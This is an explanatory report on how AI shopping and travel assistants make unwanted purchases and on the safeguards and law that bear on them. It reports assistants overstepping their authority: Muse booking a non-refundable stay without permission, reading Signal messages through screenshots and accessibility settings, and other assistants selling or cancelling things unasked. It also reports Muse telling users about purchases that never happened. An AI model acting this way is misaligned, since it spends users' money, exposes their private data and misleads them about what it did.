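| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
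|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Astra is the model behind OpenAI's dots, and users get the policy by default. The policy helped the older models much more than Astra, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful. It narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 31 percentage points to 3. Astra's rate of leaking data rose slightly with the policy, from 4.3% to 4.5%, so small differences in these figures may be noise. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so 4.3% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary shopping. But every task had a safe way to finish, and even the best model sometimes missed it.

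Payment software can block a payment until the user approves it, even if the model fails to ask. Muse's Link wallet, which uses single-use cards, works more like this. Unapproved payments should be rare with such a wallet, and the bigger problem is mistaken purchases that users approve.

Approval requests usually come late. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes instructions that Johann Rehberger extracted from Operator. Under them, Operator was to ask the user before the final step of a task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. By the final step, the assistant has already chosen the shop, the product and the terms, and the user can only accept or reject the result. An assistant with these instructions also wouldn't ask before adding an item to a cart on The RealReal, where doing so prevents other shoppers from buying it.

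One of OpenAI's own examples is a typical approval request. A user asks Operator to delete all the emails under a certain label, and Operator replies that it has selected them and asks whether to proceed. The user then has a chance to catch an execution error, such as the wrong label. But the message mostly repeats the user's own request, so it wouldn't help someone who had forgotten that one of those emails contained a receipt they needed.

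The same thing can happen with the hotel in Leeds and the father who walks with a stick. Suppose the assistant writes, "Hotel in Leeds, Friday night, £95, free cancellation until Thursday. Shall I book it?" The details are correct, and the user says yes. The assistant didn't consider the stairs when it chose the hotel, so it had no reason to mention them. The user could have thought of them herself, but nothing in the message reminded her, and a neat list of price, date and cancellation terms looks complete.

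A fixed line about access would have helped. If the assistant had to fill one in for every hotel, its message would have included "third floor, no lift" even though it knew nothing about the father. Covering the six classes of consequence described earlier would add about six such lines to each request. That seems worthwhile for a hotel, but if requests for dishwasher tablets were that long, the user would mostly learn to stop reading them.

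### Rules that users write

Users could avoid many approval requests by setting rules in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and some evening tasks. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven went beyond those goals and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

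The participants were in three groups:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had help from an AI model, which let eight actions through and passed the other ten to them, including all seven unrequested ones.
- 35 people first wrote rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

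| | Approved every action | Had help from a model | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the smallest share of unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their share was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had to approve every action. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with a model's help, but this gap was less certain and could be chance once Yan corrected for making several comparisons. Writing rules didn't reliably save time either, though it might over a longer period because users write the rules only once.

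Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so most of the rules left the decision to them. The "ask" rules sent 199 unrequested actions back to the participants, who approved 133, or 67%. The people who reviewed each action individually approved only 40% of the same seven actions.

Part of this difference could arise because people who had written "never" for a category no longer saw requests in it, which left the more permissive people. But that can't fully explain the result for the lounge pass. For spending money, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 approved the pass. Even if the other four had all refused it, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already been careful, though the experiment can't establish this.

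Yan counts all seven unrequested actions as overreach, even when a participant approved them. By this report's definition, an approved lounge pass isn't overreach, because the assistant asked first. Some participants may also have liked the idea of the lounge, especially as nobody was spending real money. Better evidence of a problem comes from what participants said before the simulated day about how they wanted the assistant to handle various actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" but later received a request to approve that same action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

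"Never" rules stopped actions, but 11 of those actions were necessary. A rule against all spending, for example, blocks the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. None of the necessary actions involved reading private information, so a "never" rule there wouldn't have blocked any of them. Even so, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", which was understandable because they couldn't know in advance which actions the assistant would propose.

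The study lasted about 11 minutes per person. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the 94 people from the original random assignment. The study also used only four broad categories, so it can't show how well people would do with narrower rules.

Narrower rules should work better for shopping. "Ask before booking anything non-refundable" would have stopped the purchase of fare A, and "only hotels with a lift" would protect the father on every trip. A rule like the second can cover a permanent need that the user forgets to mention. It is much less useful for a temporary one, such as a child's operation next Friday, because someone who remembered to write a rule about the operation could have mentioned it in the request.

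Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort other programs' tools into categories based on their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

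The program also labeled each tool by what it can do in general, regardless of how the assistant was using it. A message answering a question about a keyboard would therefore get the same label as one accepting an offer for it. Matt Robb's "Allow Always" permission had the same weakness.

### Spending limits

A spending limit is easier for software to apply than a rule about messages, because the software only has to compare two numbers. But the limit has to apply to the right amount. A $500 limit on the whole stay in Santa Monica would have stopped Muse from booking the hotel room twice, but a $500 limit per payment would not have, because each booking cost $408 plus taxes and fees.

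A budget also leaves most of the decisions open. PYMNTS gives the example of someone who tells an assistant to book a holiday for under $3,000. The assistant can choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges, all without asking again.

Suppose an assistant with a $3,000 limit spends $1,100 on flights, $1,350 on a hotel and $140 on insurance, a total of $2,590. If it has booked the wrong week and nothing is refundable, the user could lose the holiday and all of that money while the assistant is still $410 under budget. The limit prevents a $6,000 mistake, but it doesn't prevent a mistake that fits within the budget.

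A spending limit can even favour the wrong purchase. If the speaker had let her assistant spend up to 150 euros on a flight without asking, it could have bought fare A for 140 but not fare B for 200, even though fare B was cheaper for her overall. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total cost of the trip, which the assistant could work out only if it knew about the suitcase.

Spending limits are more useful for deciding when the assistant should ask for approval. In the earlier example of a household that makes 200 purchases a year, the two trips accounted for 36% of the expected loss. If only the trips cost more than 100 euros, a rule to ask above that amount would produce two approval requests a year, and the household would have time to read both carefully. The other 198 purchases would go through without approval, so the rule would not catch small errors such as buying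 a shampoo nobody likes.

The limit also has to be up to date when the assistant pays. Suppose a company lowers its purchasing assistant's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 just after the software checks a $15,000 order against the old limit. If the software doesn't check again before it pays, the order goes through.

The same could happen at home. Suppose a woman loses her job on Tuesday and halves her assistant's weekly shopping budget. If the assistant already checked Wednesday's order against the old budget on Monday, it could still overspend. Checking again just before payment would take a fraction of a second, but it would help only if she had remembered to change the budget, which she might forget to do after losing her job.

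No spending limit would have prevented the keyboard sale, the gym cancellation or the blocked handbags, because in those cases the assistant didn't spend anything.

### Signed records of permission

If an assistant makes a purchase the user didn't want, somebody may have to work out what the user had allowed. Partly for this purpose, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a shared set of technical rules for payments by AI assistants, in September 2025. It centers on the mandate, a digital record of permission with a cryptographic signature. The signature is a code calculated from the record's contents with a secret key. If anyone later changes the price or the product, the code no longer matches, so the shop and the payment company can detect the change.

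The original design had three kinds of mandate:

- A cart mandate records the exact items and price that the user approved.
- An intent mandate records conditions for a purchase the assistant may make while the user is away, such as a maximum price.
- A payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an AI assistant was involved.

A cart mandate is a signed approval step, and an intent mandate is a signed standing instruction. The signature makes it much harder to dispute what the user agreed to, but it doesn't make the user's decision better informed. The speaker would have signed for a 140-euro flight, and the record would have proved that she agreed to fare A.

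Critics think AP2 also does too little about purchases the user never agreed to. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an assistant to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The assistant orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the assistant's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

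The purchase can go through despite an instruction not to buy, because that instruction stays within the provider's system. The shop checks only whether the assistant has access to the account. The user may have granted that access weeks earlier, and it still works.

Luitel wants the provider to turn each request into limits that other companies' software can read, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve these limits, the provider would sign them, and the shop would check them before accepting an order. The companies would also attach the same reference number to their records of the task so that an investigator could link them. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require these assistants to keep real-time records, but Luitel points out that it wouldn't expressly require records that connect across companies.

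The headline says that Google's system, AP2, is no help when an assistant buys something the user didn't approve. The article is milder and says that AP2 meets some of these requirements. Its main criticism is that AP2 doesn't settle who bears the loss (a question for the law), how long companies must keep the evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it.

A defender of AP2 could reply that a mandate can block a purchase as well as document it. The user in the shirt example never signed for a cart or a future purchase, so a shop or payment company that required a valid mandate would have refused the order. This is a good reply, but it applies only where companies require mandates. An assistant with a saved card and a working login might still be able to use the ordinary checkout, which doesn't require one. Luitel and a defender of AP2 should therefore at least agree that somebody has to check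 the permission before payment.

According to PYMNTS, a newer system called the Legal Context Protocol records the terms the shop offered and what the assistant accepted, and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The record could also be useful before the purchase if it lets that person see, for example, that a fare is non-refundable.

### Purchases the user can undo

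Approval steps, standing rules and spending limits work only if someone has anticipated the problem, at least roughly. Being able to undo a purchase also protects the user against problems nobody anticipated. Eight of Operator's 13 errors were minor because a user could fix them in a few minutes.

The law already makes many purchases reversible. In the EU, people who buy goods online usually have 14 days after delivery to change their minds, though they may have to pay for return postage. This right doesn't apply to passenger flights, or to hotel rooms and rental cars booked for particular dates. In the household example, it covers most of the clothes and gadgets, where the average error costs 40 euros, but none of the trips, where the average error costs 600 euros.

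US rules require airlines to either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, as long as they book at least a week before departure. The speaker is flying to her talk the same day, so she wouldn't qualify.

A day is long enough for the user to catch errors that show on a receipt, such as a wrong date or an unwanted purchase, but rarely long enough to catch an unmet need that she discovers on arrival. The father, for example, finds out about the stairs on Friday evening, after free cancellation has ended.

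A refundable ticket gives travellers longer to cancel but costs more, and at the prices used earlier it paid off only for those with more than a one-in-three chance of cancelling. For most travellers, it isn't worth buying on every trip. An assistant that asked how firm the dates were could buy one only when the trip was uncertain enough to justify the price.

A hold on a fare can be cheaper, because it only has to last until the user answers a question. The traveller with a backpack saved 16 euros on average by finding out whether his trip would move, but lost that saving if fare A went up by 20 euros while he was in a meeting. If the airline charged 5 euros to hold the fare, he could answer after the meeting and still save 11 euros on average.

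Holds can harm other people, as the test on The RealReal showed. If millions of assistants reserved seats while their users decided, flights would look full when they weren't, and airlines would probably charge more for holds or stop offering them.

Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. The assistant announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the user cancels, and the user can still undo the action afterwards. This takes almost no effort when the user agrees. But the assistant treats silence as consent, so a countdown suits an order for dishwasher tablets much better than a message inviting a stranger to the user's home. Robb was unavailable on the evening of the keyboard sale, so a countdown would have ended before he could cancel.

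Undoing a purchase doesn't necessarily undo its effects on others. Robb could have relisted the keyboard the next morning, but the buyer had already made the trip. Andrew's assistant had no way to restore the stranger's place in the gym class after cancelling it.

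## Would more knowledge of the user or a more capable model remove the errors?

Approval steps, spending limits and refunds reduce the damage when an assistant lacks a fact about its user. Giving the assistant more information about the user, or a better model, might prevent the error in the first place, but these remedies address different errors. The speaker's assistant bought fare A because it had no record of her suitcase, and a better model would have had no record of it either. A better model might help when an assistant has a note about the father's stick but still books a third-floor room with no lift, because the assistant already has the information it needs.

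### What an assistant can look up

A language model doesn't carry anything over from one task to the next by itself, so the surrounding software has to store information about the user and add the relevant parts to each request. The assistant can search a calendar or mailbox through a connector. For its own memory, the software typically writes short notes after a conversation, such as "prefers aisle seats", and later retrieves the notes closest in meaning to the new request. This works well for a seat preference when the user books a flight, but it can miss relevant notes that don't resemble the request. For example, "book a hotel in Leeds" may not retrieve a note that the user's father has had his hip replaced, even if he is coming on the trip.

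Each source could fill in some of the needs that earlier examples left out, and each has its own way of going wrong:

| Where the assistant looks | What it might find | How it might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The child's surgery on Friday morning | Nobody entered it |
| Email | A warning that the talk may move | The organiser phoned instead |
| Past purchases | A suitcase fee on every earlier flight | The shoes in the last order were a present |
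| Stored notes | "Dad walks with a stick" | She has changed her mind since |
| Messages | Her sister's decision to come too | Her sister was joking |

Experiments show that this kind of information can help enormously. Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptArena*, gave assistants 480 tasks on test versions of an online shop, a discussion forum and a map site. Each task depended on one or two preferences of an invented user, such as driving rather than cycling, which the request didn't mention. The researchers then varied what the assistant had to go on:

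| Information about the user | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Two past sessions, picked by software | 15.6% | 12.7% | 10.4% |
| A full list of preferences | 68.3% | 51.0% | 25.2% |
| Only what the task needs | 82.9% | 71.0% | 40.8% |

Gemini-3-Pro went from failing nearly every task to passing most of them once it had the right fact in plain words. Working the fact out from past behaviour was much harder. Two people who looked at a sample of the same records identified the user's preference about 86% of the time, so the information was there. The software picked out a session containing it in 72% of tasks, but Gemini-3-Pro's actions matched the preference in only 28% of tasks, and it completed fewer than half of those tasks.

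The gains depended on having the right person's history. When given the records of a user with opposite tastes instead, Gemini-3-Pro scored 7.5%, about the same as with no history.

*PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that used real websites, 100 invented users and requests such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". Without any browsing history, GPT-5.4-mini reached a page that satisfied the literal request in 80% of the single-site tasks. It passed none of them because, as with fare A, satisfying the literal request wasn't enough. Passing also required the right website and the right preference. With a well-organised memory, the same model passed 59%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with 63%. When a task ran across two or three websites, the best score was 26%. Scores also fell as the histories got longer, so keeping more records isn't enough.

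Real shoppers would gain less than this. Both studies used tasks that an assistant could hardly pass without the missing preference, and most purchases aren't like that. In their shopping test, Wang and colleagues moved some of a customer's requirements out of the request and into a profile. GPT-5 bought exactly the right product 36.4% of the time with the profile, compared with 40.8% when the customer stated everything. Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better with the profile than with the full request. A good profile can apparently replace much of what a user would otherwise have to type.

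### Facts that nobody wrote down

In all these tests, the records contain the fact the assistant needs because the researchers put it there, but in real life the records don't always contain it.

The speaker may know that the organisers of her talk are unreliable but never have written it in an email. A man who is short of money until payday probably hasn't noted that in his calendar. Memory can help only when the facts behind a purchase are on record, and none of these studies measured how often that is the case for real purchases.

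Missing records can also mislead. A parent's calendar may be empty on Friday because she is free, or because she didn't need a reminder of her child's surgery. An assistant that assumes she is free has less reason to ask her than one with no calendar access, so in this case having access makes a scheduling mistake more likely.

### Records that the assistant misreads

Assistants also make errors with facts they do have, most simply by ignoring them. In the harder tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system gave the assistant the correct, up-to-date value 55 times, but the assistant acted on it only 30 times.

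The opposite failure is to rely on a preference the user never had. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a conversation in which an assistant makes a suggestion and the user, instead of accepting it, asks when their passport expires. A memory program called LangMem still stored the suggestion as something the user wanted. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four assistants in the test followed the supposed preference without checking. This seems worse than having no memory, because the assistant treats its own suggestion as the user's instruction.

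Even a real preference may apply only to some situations. In another case from the same study, the user agreed to an arrangement about video calls with an explicit restriction. All four assistants correctly set up a video call with one contact, Leah, but three also wrongly set one up with the user's editor, Priya. Similarly, an assistant could book the cheapest flight for a traveller's trip with her father because she takes the cheapest flight when she is alone. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports assistants making this kind of mistake when they apply one user's preference for settling things quickly to a choice several people share.

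Preferences also change. MemSyco-Bench found that old preferences persisted after the user had updated them. *HabitusMem* (2026) presents a memory system built to keep up with such changes, but lists withdrawn preferences among the system's weak points.

Even a true and current memory can do harm if it is irrelevant to the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) looks at cases where notes about a user's personality, such as being careful with money, lead an assistant to choose worse settings for an unrelated task. For example, an assistant that remembers a user always buys supermarket-brand pasta might buy her the cheapest travel insurance, which doesn't cover her heart condition. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that assistants made more errors in their instructions to other software when given memories of the user, even though the memories were true.

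A better model should avoid many of these mistakes. It could notice that nobody accepted the suggestion, or that Priya and Leah are different people. But even a careful reading of a user's last ten bookings, all cheap flights, can't tell the model whether she wants another cheap flight for her honeymoon.

### What the access costs

An assistant has to read a user's messages to look for needs the user left out. A Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, covers more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour by Muse, many of them from a group where Meta employees flag problems.

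One employee's Muse usually sent him weather and tide information for fishing. One day it added two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with it or discussed banking, and he feared that the balances were somebody else's. Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She didn't recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse's default set-up on Android phones included permission to read notifications, which can contain message text.

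Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said it had already dealt with them. It said people must explicitly grant access to other apps, and that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning the model had made the information up. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real.

If Muse hallucinated the bank details of that employee's neighbour, Meta didn't leak them, but an assistant that invents a bank balance could also misjudge what its user can afford. Access to a user's phone doesn't guarantee good judgement about spending. According to the same posts, Muse told people about purchases that never happened and made up prices for things they did buy, which cost them money. One employee reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

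Muse's reading of Signal messages is harder to dismiss. Reuters and staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, got Muse to read the messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Apple has since restricted the method that worked on its laptops.

Users also can't fully reverse their decision to share. In the Los Angeles Times report on Matt Robb's keyboard, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an assistant with access to a credit card can take in the card's whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Sharing an inbox also exposes messages from friends and relatives who never agreed to let an assistant read them.

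An assistant that holds more personal details can give more of them away. Liu gave assistants twelve details about each user, including a passport number and a health condition, and had them fill in booking forms. The assistants sent the provider a detail it didn't need in 2.4% of cases on ordinary forms, and in 58% when the form had two extra fields marked "recommended".

An assistant can learn many of the needs a user leaves out by asking, which takes little effort and exposes less than access to the user's data. The mother can answer "Do you have to be home by a certain time?" in a few seconds, and she can say "by Thursday night" without mentioning a hospital. Giving the assistant access to her mailbox would save her those few seconds on every trip but expose years of correspondence. For people who keep a calendar, sharing it seems a reasonable compromise, since it lets the assistant spot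 scheduling conflicts without exposing much else.

### The case that better models will fix it

Scores on shopping and travel tests have risen from one model to the next:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Products matching preferences from old chats (Yu and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 49.0% | GPT-5: 64.5% |
| Exactly the right product on a copy of a shopping site (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1: 26.0% | GPT-5: 32.7% |

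*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on deliveries, local services and travel bookings. Its 56 invented users have more than 2,000 preferences between them, some of which change from one task to the next. The assistant has to learn these preferences from conversations and shopping records, and sometimes has to ask. Without extended reasoning, three successive models from one Chinese series, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.1, scored 30.7%, 34.2% and 42.0%. With extended reasoning, the scores changed much less from model to model, at 36.4%, 35.9% and 39.4%.

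Larger models also do better. In Liu's booking test, an assistant passed only if it made the right choice, protected the user's details, stayed within its authority and reported truthfully. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 4 passed 10% of the time and the largest 82%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made far fewer unauthorised transactions than the GPT-5.6 models, even without written instructions on when to ask. Most of the models in these comparisons are already old, so current assistants probably do better.

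If more knowledge of the user or a more capable model would remove these errors, they should become less common, as earlier weaknesses have. For example, assistants used to get stuck on web pages, and now they mostly don't.

The details are less encouraging for needs the user leaves out. In Yu and colleagues' test, nearly all the improvement was in the voucher tasks, where GPT-4o succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-5 54%. On single products, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-4.1 78% and GPT-5 75%, which are too close to rank with a hundred tasks of each kind. The newer model was much better at handling several constraints at once, but not noticeably better at matching one person's taste.

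### What a better model still lacks

If assistants fail mainly because they aren't capable enough, more capable models should make fewer errors even with no information about the user. If they fail because they lack that information, all models should do about equally badly without it, and their performance should differ once they have it.

Shin and colleagues' results strongly suggest that missing facts about the user caused the errors. Without a user profile, all six models they tested scored between 7.3% and 9.2%. With the needed preference, the models scored between 41% and 83%. Gemini-3-Pro scored highest with the preference but second from last without a profile. The models' ability therefore made a large difference only when they had the preference.

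That test gave the assistants only past records to learn from, but an assistant can also ask the user questions. In Liu's test, where a simulated user answered questions, the smallest Gemma 4 model asked 22% of the questions that the situation required and the largest asked 82%. The largest also asked fewer unnecessary questions, about one in every 33 tasks compared with one in every two for the smallest. This is probably the best argument that a more capable model would remove the errors, since it may be better at finding out details it wasn't given, such as the suitcase.

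In Liu's test, however, the assistant had cues to ask its questions. The user's notes included lines like "Ask me before you book one", or the instructions set a price above which the assistant needed approval. The mother's request for a flight home contained no cue to ask about Friday morning.

A hypothetical example shows how a more capable model and more knowledge of the user would work together. Suppose 70% of the facts that matter to a user's purchases are on record, and the assistant finds and uses each of those 90% of the time. It then takes account of 63% of all the facts that matter. A perfect model would raise that only to 70%. If it also asked questions that brought out half of the unrecorded facts, it would reach 85%.

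Greater ability can also make things worse. Suppose the airline sells fare A only on its own website. An assistant that can search only a comparison site buys the speaker fare C for 165 euros, which costs her 238 euros on average after the taxi and the risk of a new date. A more capable assistant finds and buys the cheaper fare A for 140 euros, but that costs her 263 euros on average, 25 more than fare C.

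Muse's reading of Signal messages fits this pattern. When testers asked for the messages, Muse combined the laptop's screenshot function with Apple's accessibility settings instead of using Meta's official connectors. A less capable assistant would have reported that it couldn't open Signal, which is what most Signal users would want. Similarly, the small model in the tests of blind goal-directedness seldom did damage because it could barely use a computer.

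So someone who doubts that greater capability would remove the errors would expect more capable assistants to make fewer mistakes in total, but also some that weaker ones couldn't make. The evidence is mixed. Liu found that larger models served their users more faithfully, but cites *DECEPTICON*, an earlier test of manipulative website designs, in which larger models were easier to steer. A more capable assistant is also more likely to consider luggage before it buys fare A, and for flights that may well matter more than its ability to find bargains.

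### Must the doubt be built in?

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argues that designers should stop giving machines fixed goals. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and treat what people say and do as evidence. An assistant built this way would take "the cheapest flight" as a strong hint that the speaker cares about money, but its uncertainty would still give it a reason to check before paying, as in the off-switch game. In Russell's view, correcting errors one at a time leaves the fixed goal in place, so an assistant will keep sacrificing whatever the corrections don't mention, with more serious results as it becomes more capable.

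The alternative is ordinary engineering, in which developers test the assistant, find out how it fails, then retrain it or add a rule. If this is enough, each kind of error should become rare after developers discover it, and new kinds should appear less and less often.

Engineering has produced some impressive results for purchases without a new theory of uncertainty. Liu wrote a simple program, without a language model, that followed the user's latest note, checked the options in order of price and asked only when the user's rules required it. It passed every booking task without asking an unnecessary question. Yu and colleagues trained a small model and raised its success rate from 25% to 63.5%, almost level with GPT-5. Training on examples brought the rate to 51.5%, rewards for good results raised it to 59.5%, and rewards for consulting the right conversations and products added the last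 4 points.

But every requirement Liu's program handled came from a known list. Fixes helped less when language models did the same job. Across the 17 models, assistants sent a detail that the user had asked to be consulted about in 22% of cases. Liu tried extra instructions and filters on two of the models, but neither eliminated the problem. The best of these raised the overall success rate by 9 points.

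Russell's approach also has a gap, as the mother's noon flight showed. Someone has to make sure that the assistant is uncertain about the right things. For flights and hotels, those are roughly the six classes of consequence, and covering them is again ordinary engineering. A rule to ask before any non-refundable booking provides much of the benefit of built-in doubt without the mathematics. Russell's argument is stronger for assistants with broad powers and vague orders, where nobody can list the relevant consequences in advance.

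An experiment could help separate the two views. Developers could train an assistant to check five of the six classes, leaving out companions, and then ask it to book a hotel for a user whose father is coming. If it asked who would be staying, the training would have carried over to a need that nobody had listed. If it checked the dates, the total price and the cancellation terms and then booked the room on the third floor, the result would lend some support to Russell's view.

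## Who bears the cost of a wrong purchase?

If an assistant books the third-floor room despite its training, who pays for the mistake depends mainly on payment and contract law. Most of that law predates these assistants.

Suppose a woman in the United States tells her AI assistant to book a refundable hotel room for under $300 without checking with her first. The assistant books a non-refundable one for $250. Two days later her meeting is cancelled, and the hotel keeps the money. She could try to recover it from her bank, the hotel or the assistant's provider. Her case is stronger than that of the speaker with fare A, because she stated the condition that the assistant broke.

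### Asking the bank

If the money came from a debit card, a US rule called Regulation E limits what the customer can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. But it excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

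The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, that a customer who lets a family member or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person goes further than allowed.

Settling whether an assistant is legally a "person" probably wouldn't help the account holder. If the assistant or the company behind it counts as one, she gave it access to her account and the exclusion applies. If the assistant is only a tool, she made the transfer herself by using it. Telling the bank now would protect her only against the assistant's future payments.

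Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and she would owe nothing if a stranger used her card number online. But according to the CFPB, use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority is what others can reasonably infer from the cardholder's behaviour, and an assistant that books in her name with her card looks authorised to any hotel. The regulation's commentary treats a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority the same way Regulation E does.

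Under Regulation Z, cardholders can dispute a charge for something they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, such as the wrong quantity or a late delivery (CFPB, *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*). They have to write to the card company within 60 days of the statement. They can then withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, which can take up to 90 days.

The customer's difficulty is that her agreement with the assistant failed, while the hotel offered exactly what it had agreed to provide, a non-refundable room on the right night. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, warns that customers who simply dislike an assistant's choice have a reason to present their complaint as a failed delivery.

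Cardholders can raise most claims they have against a seller with the card company, but they must first try to settle the matter with the seller. They lose this right once they have paid off the disputed amount. The purchase must be over $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase took place, and the CFPB allows states to drop the price and distance limits. The right doesn't create a new claim, so a cardholder disputing a hotel booking would still need to have a claim against the hotel.

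Card companies can offer more protection than the law requires. Kiplinger, a personal finance publication, reports that American Express is the only credit card provider with protection against incorrect purchases by AI. A customer whose assistant booked a suitable room with the wrong refund terms would benefit only if the protection covers that kind of error. Mastercard tells developers that its standard dispute process and chargeback rights apply to assistants' purchases. A chargeback takes a card payment back from the seller.

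Kiplinger also suggests giving an assistant a separate checking account with a limited balance. That caps the loss, but payments from a checking account generally come under Regulation E, so the user gives up the extra dispute rights of a credit card.

### Asking the hotel

She almost certainly has a contract with the hotel, even though she never saw its terms. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in 1999 as a model law for US states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

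The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does. Under Minnesota's version (Minnesota Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The drafters called an electronic agent its user's tool and wrote that people are generally responsible for the results of using their tools. They foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to take this into account.

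The Act also has a rule that protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, but it doesn't cover mistakes made by their own program. Suppose she had used the hotel's website herself and typed 11 nights instead of 1. If the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she could get out of the booking by telling the hotel promptly, as long as she hadn't benefited from it.

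The drafters left errors by programs mostly to the general law of mistake. Under that law, a buyer has a considerably stronger case if the seller had reason to know about the error. This hotel received a valid order for a room it had described correctly. Unless it had agreed to check a signed mandate, it had no way to know that the customer wanted a refundable one.

Some retailers' terms now count an assistant's purchases as the customer's own. Target updated its terms in March 2026, before launching a shopping assistant based on Google's Gemini. If a customer authorises the assistant, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you", Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. Futurism quotes another clause that makes customers responsible for reviewing what the assistant does and promptly reporting anything unauthorised.

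These terms probably change little, since US law would usually treat the purchases as the customer's anyway. Target told Business Insider that its standard return policy still applies, so a customer whose assistant buys the wrong toaster can return it, which solves most of the problem. The hotel guest can't do the same because her room was non-refundable.

### When the seller's software gets it wrong

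She would have a much better claim if the hotel's own software had misled her. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't allow this.

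In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages for the extra fare. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

Air Canada's software gave a customer false information, and the customer relied on it. In the hotel case, the seller's information was correct and the buyer's assistant failed to act on it. The principle that people must answer for their software would therefore favour the hotel. It could help the buyer against the assistant's provider, however, if the assistant had told her that the room was refundable, because the provider's software would then have misinformed the provider's own customer. A Canadian small-claims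 decision doesn't bind an American court, but its reasoning is easy to follow.

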